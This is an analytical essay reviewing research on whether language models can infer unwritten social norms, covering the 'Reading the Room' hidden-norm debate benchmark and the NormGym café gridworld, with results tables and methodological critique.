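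Written norms still need interpretation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles, which may no longer matter once the emergency is over. Written norms also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a related problem. Each person has an assistant that estimates the person's values and pulls the person towards that estimate. At every step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate and the person's current values. If those values change by v per step, the estimate trails them by v/λ, so an assistant that closes 5% of the gap each time stays 20 steps behind.

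When the assistants' pull is strong and unchanging, people in the model adapt too slowly to changes in the world. This follows largely from the assumption that assistants pull people towards an old estimate. This result is a good reason to keep a system's norms up to date, but someone could do that by revising a written list every month.

Hadfield and colleagues accept part of the reply. They propose new institutions that would write down a community's norms, collect examples and answer AI agents' questions about doubtful cases. An agent that could consult such an institution would often not need to infer the norms. Normative competence would matter mainly for unwritten norms, including most of those at Priya's lunch table.

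### A debate with a hidden entry requirement

*Reading the Room* (Wynn et al., October 2026) tests whether language models can learn such norms. Three models debate expert-level multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro collection. Two are copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and act as established members who know and follow a hidden norm. The third, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, is the newcomer.

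If the newcomer's message follows the norm, it can read the members' answers and reasoning, which improve its own answers. Otherwise, the members reply "No response." The newcomer works through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each. It only watches on the first question, then takes part more and more often.

Of the 48 norms, 38 involve ordinary words, symbols and layouts. Examples are including a dagger symbol, using the word "line" exactly twice and writing fewer than 30 words. The other ten use invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Some of the 38 are familiar chatbot habits, such as opening with "Great question!". A model could have learned these habits in training, but not that this group requires them.

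As a baseline, Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. It hardly ever followed the norm, even when the newcomer was Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. But they never mentioned a norm in the baseline prompt. They only told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage. As in the group-chat tests, the model may have failed mainly because it was not looking for a norm.

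The team then added a normative module, a second model that edits the newcomer's draft before the members see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit reads transcripts of past debates and makes the draft resemble the members' messages. It never states a norm.
- Infer + Edit first summarises the norm in one or two sentences and then edits the draft to fit.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that drew no response, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them.
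- Theory of Mind records what it believes the norm to be, what it is unsure about and what each member seems to believe. It revises these records after every debate.

Each module ran on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. Averaged over the modules, the newcomer's messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 nano. Infer + Edit varied most between models, scoring 63.3% with Gemma, 11.9% with GPT-5 nano and 5.9% with Qwen.

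Direct Edit had the highest average of the four modules, at 61.4%, but it is poorly suited to explaining violations because it has no norm to cite. It can make a message fit in without representing why other messages don't.

Success also depended on the kind of norm:

| What the norm requires | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| A small insertion, such as a symbol or set phrase | 60.8% |
| A word used at least a given number of times | 41.8% |
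| An invented word in place of an ordinary one | 30.1% |
| A word used exactly a given number of times | 17.2% |

These differences mix two abilities. A model may know that it has to replace every "and" with "drendal" and still miss one.

Some of the failures may also come from the prompts. Contrastive's editing prompt specifies plain text without special characters, although many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. With Qwen3 8B, this module's compliance was 79% when the norm required a star symbol and 0% when it required a star emoji. The Theory of Mind prompts include an instruction to ignore differences in length, although some of the norms limit length.

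More elaborate reasoning about the members did not help much. On six norms, a Theory of Mind module running on Qwen3 8B scored 20.0%. When it also estimated what each member thought about the newcomer, it scored 21.1% but needed 40% more model calls for each update.

### Copying members' quirks

In a further test, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks unrelated to the norm. If the norm was to include a smiley, for example, one member might also write everything in lower case. The members never penalised anyone for leaving out a quirk, so a newcomer that understood the norm could ignore the quirks.

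The modules copied the quirks anyway. Pairs of modules and models that followed the norm better also tended to copy more quirks, and many pairs copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which are meant to take sanctions into account, copied somewhat less. In one case, the Theory of Mind module identified the norm, which was to include a lightning bolt, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were all quirks.

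Copying every habit is a sensible strategy when doing so is not penalised. A newcomer whose message contains the lightning bolt and all three quirks gets a reply, and has no reason to suspect that the lightning bolt alone would have been enough. To find out, it would have to drop one habit at a time and see whether the members still replied. The Theory of Mind module also received the members' messages without names, which made it harder to notice that a habit belonged to only one member.

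Children also copy unnecessary actions, though Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers did so less when copying had a downside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people tend to identify, adopt and enforce local norms from an early age, and copying can be part of that.

They therefore designed a test in which copying the other members' quirks would leave the newcomer little room to answer the question. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Both accuracy and compliance with the norm dropped steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half.

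Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without distinguishing norms from noise. That is probably right for these models, but the experiment changed the quirks themselves as well as how much of the word limit copying them used up. A small symbol is harder to notice in a message that begins with a sonnet. Testing the same sonnets without a word limit could have shown how much of the drop came from the limit.

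### A café with unwritten rules

NormGym, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, tests stronger models and makes sanctions much easier to see. Hadfield, a leading advocate of normative competence, co-authored both studies, so the argument and much of the evidence for it come from the same group of researchers.

The newcomer in NormGym moves around a grid that represents a café. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. At each step it can move one square or wait, and it receives a picture of the café and every agent's position. The other agents are simple programs, and most have the hidden norm built in. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on it for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation.

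The 50 norms fall into four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must zigzag away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. Its prompt includes an instruction to infer the norm and an explanation of the red crosses. After each step, it records its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. Li and colleagues then freeze the last belief and test the newcomer three times in the café and three times in a new place, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by simply taking that route.

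To learn the norm, the newcomer has to use unpunished behaviour as well as penalties. Suppose it considers two possible norms about doors and sees three agents leave:

| What happens | "Leave only by the left door" | "Never leave by the bottom door" |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves by the bottom door and gets a red cross | Possible | Possible |
| An agent leaves by the left door without a cross | Possible | Possible |
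| An agent leaves by the right door without a cross | Ruled out | Possible |

The penalty shows that something is wrong with the bottom door, but only the unpunished exit on the right separates the two norms.

The main score is joint success. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation:

joint success = successful tests / all tests

If agents were scored only on how few violations they committed, they could score well by standing still. Li and colleagues also trained simple game-playing programs by trial and error on each norm. Without penalties, the programs completed almost all the tasks in the café, but with penalties they waited on about 55% of their steps and rarely finished.

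### Learning the norm and being told it

The table shows joint success in the café by family, followed by the totals for the café and the new places.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | Café | New places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
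| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result per norm | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals there, so the task was rarely too hard for it. Its score dropped only slightly in new places, which suggests it had learned norms and not just safe routes through one café. Its 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it would be if the 150 tests were independent, because all three café tests of each norm depend on the same learning period.

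GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56.0% of Li and colleagues' tests when it had to learn the norm and 9.3% when they told it the norm. Telling it the norm therefore eliminated about five-sixths of its failures, so finding the norm is evidently the hard part for this model. The result also supports the view that developers should tell a system whatever norms they can.

Li and colleagues based the human score on the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, so about four people tried each norm. If each of four people had only a 41% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59^4). The team intended the score to show that people can solve most of these problems, and it does, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

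### What the models believed

Li and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare each model's stated belief with the true norm after every step. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised. People who checked a sample of 300 ratings agreed with 70% of them and disagreed with 14%. But they saw the judge's reasons first, which may have made them more likely to agree.

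A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents behaved acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this supposed norm, and none drew a penalty. The model changed its belief only when it received a penalty itself.

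The model's limited memory does not explain this. The record covers only the last ten steps, but the agents made about three such moves per step, so it would have included roughly 30 of them. Even if the model had assumed a 50% chance of overlooking each red cross, ten unpunished moves in a row should have counted heavily against its belief, because the chance of overlooking all ten crosses would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

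The prompts may explain part of the general pattern, though. They state in words when the newcomer has received a penalty and keep up to five older penalties in its memory, but other agents' penalties appear only as red crosses in the current picture. The comparison would be fairer if the prompts described and stored both kinds in the same way.

Models also inferred norms that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, again acting as judge, classified 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs as spurious. Another 29% only repeated information from the prompt, such as the need to avoid collisions. In one case, Claude correctly described a queue that bends to the left but invented a compulsory exit route and several areas that agents had to keep clear.

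Claude had the highest joint success despite these extra rules, because a newcomer can often obey an imaginary rule without harm. The extra rules would do harm if the same model had to detect and explain violations, because it would accuse agents who had done nothing wrong and cite norms that their community does not have.

### Training a small model to infer norms

Li and colleagues also tried to train this ability into Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. For each answer, the model received a reward if the answer was correct, and the training made rewarded answers more likely. There were four versions:

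- Norm selection: the model reads a record of events and picks the norm from a list.
- Compliant action: it chooses a next move that makes progress without breaking the norm.
- Norm judgement: it decides whether another agent's move breaks the norm.
- Action and judgement: it practises both of these skills.

| Training | Accuracy on the trained task, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
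|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0% |
| Norm selection | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Norm judgement | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Action and judgement | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The norm judgement task is the closest to violation detection. Half of the test moves were violations, so guessing would score 50%. The small model improved to 80%, and to 84% after the combined training. The model could therefore learn to recognise violations of norms that nobody had stated, as long as they resembled the norms it had trained on.

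This skill transferred poorly to a full run in the café. The rise from 0% to 13.7% is statistically weak evidence because it represents only seven of 51 tests (three for each of 17 norms). The trained models still barely changed their beliefs after seeing what happened to others. Larger models might gain more from the same training, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Imitation and inference

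Li and colleagues also tested whether models succeed in NormGym by copying other agents. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as waiting after every move. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. This seems to contradict the finding that models copy whatever they see.

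The experiments differ in ways that could explain the results:

| | Wynn and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested for copying | GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B as modules | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Norms | Features of a text, such as a symbol or a word | Rules about where and when to move |
| Sanctions | "No response", sent only to the newcomer | A red cross on any agent that breaks the norm |
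| Irrelevant habits | Quirks of individual members | One habit shared by all the other agents |
| Sign of failure | The newcomer copies a quirk | The newcomer fails the test or names the habit as the norm |

GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the debate, and it had already mastered all eight norms. Visible sanctions probably helped too, since a newcomer in NormGym can see which behaviour draws a penalty. In the debate, the members never break the norm, so the newcomer sees sanctions only for its own messages.

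The two teams also measured different things. If GPT-5.6 Sol had waited after every move just because everyone else did, it could still have reached both goals without a violation, and NormGym would have counted that as a success. In the debate, the same behaviour would count as copying a quirk. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have imitated more than its score reflects.

The other agents' habits also misled the model to some extent. It did worse on two of the eight norms, both of which forbade using a door. In one of these cases, it wrongly inferred a norm about queueing and giving way from the other agents' habit of pausing, although it did not name the pausing itself as the norm.

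The evidence suggests that a strong model that sees clear sanctions can usually tell a norm from a shared habit, at least for norms that are easy for it, while weaker models with little feedback copy both. To test whether the model or the feedback matters more, researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol as a module in the debate and have members sometimes break the norm and receive the same silence.

### How far the results apply to human conversation

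Both experiments make sanctions more reliable than they are in real life. In NormGym, a red cross marks the offending agent immediately after every violation. In the debate, silence always means that the newcomer broke the norm, whereas people in a real chat may not reply because they are busy or have nothing to add.

Unreliable sanctions make unpunished behaviour weaker evidence. If s is the chance that a violation draws a visible sanction, the chance that n violations in a row all go unpunished is

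(1 − s)^n

In NormGym every violation is punished (s = 1), so a single unpunished move rules out a supposed norm. Among strangers, s may be closer to 0.4, judging by Rai and colleagues' survey. It would then take nine unpunished cases to reduce the chance of seeing no penalties under a real norm to about 1% (0.6^9). A model that did not use 173 clear cases in a café is unlikely to learn much from nine ambiguous ones in a chat.

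Real conversations are also harder because several norms apply at once, members disagree about them, and the norms can change. A program can check every norm in these experiments by counting words or looking at positions, but such a program could not detect what was wrong with Tom's remark, because that depends on what Priya's news meant to her.

On the other hand, arbitrary norms prevent models from using their main advantage, which is how much they already know about what people find acceptable. Most human norms have some recognisable purpose. Under ordinary norms, a model that sees Lena comfort Priya does not have to consider whether Lena spoke because it was an even-numbered turn. A human newcomer can also ask a colleague how things are done, which neither experiment allows. A score of 55% on invented norms is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude Opus 5 would work out the norms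 of a real office. The rate there could be higher or lower.

The kinds of mistake are more likely to carry over than the scores. A model that joins a forum may mistake the habits of a few prominent members for norms and overlook many harmless exceptions. Before it flags anyone for breaking an inferred norm, it should search earlier conversations for members who did the same thing without objection. Wynn and colleagues propose a similar check for sanctions, asking whether the group would still have sanctioned a message without the suspected feature.
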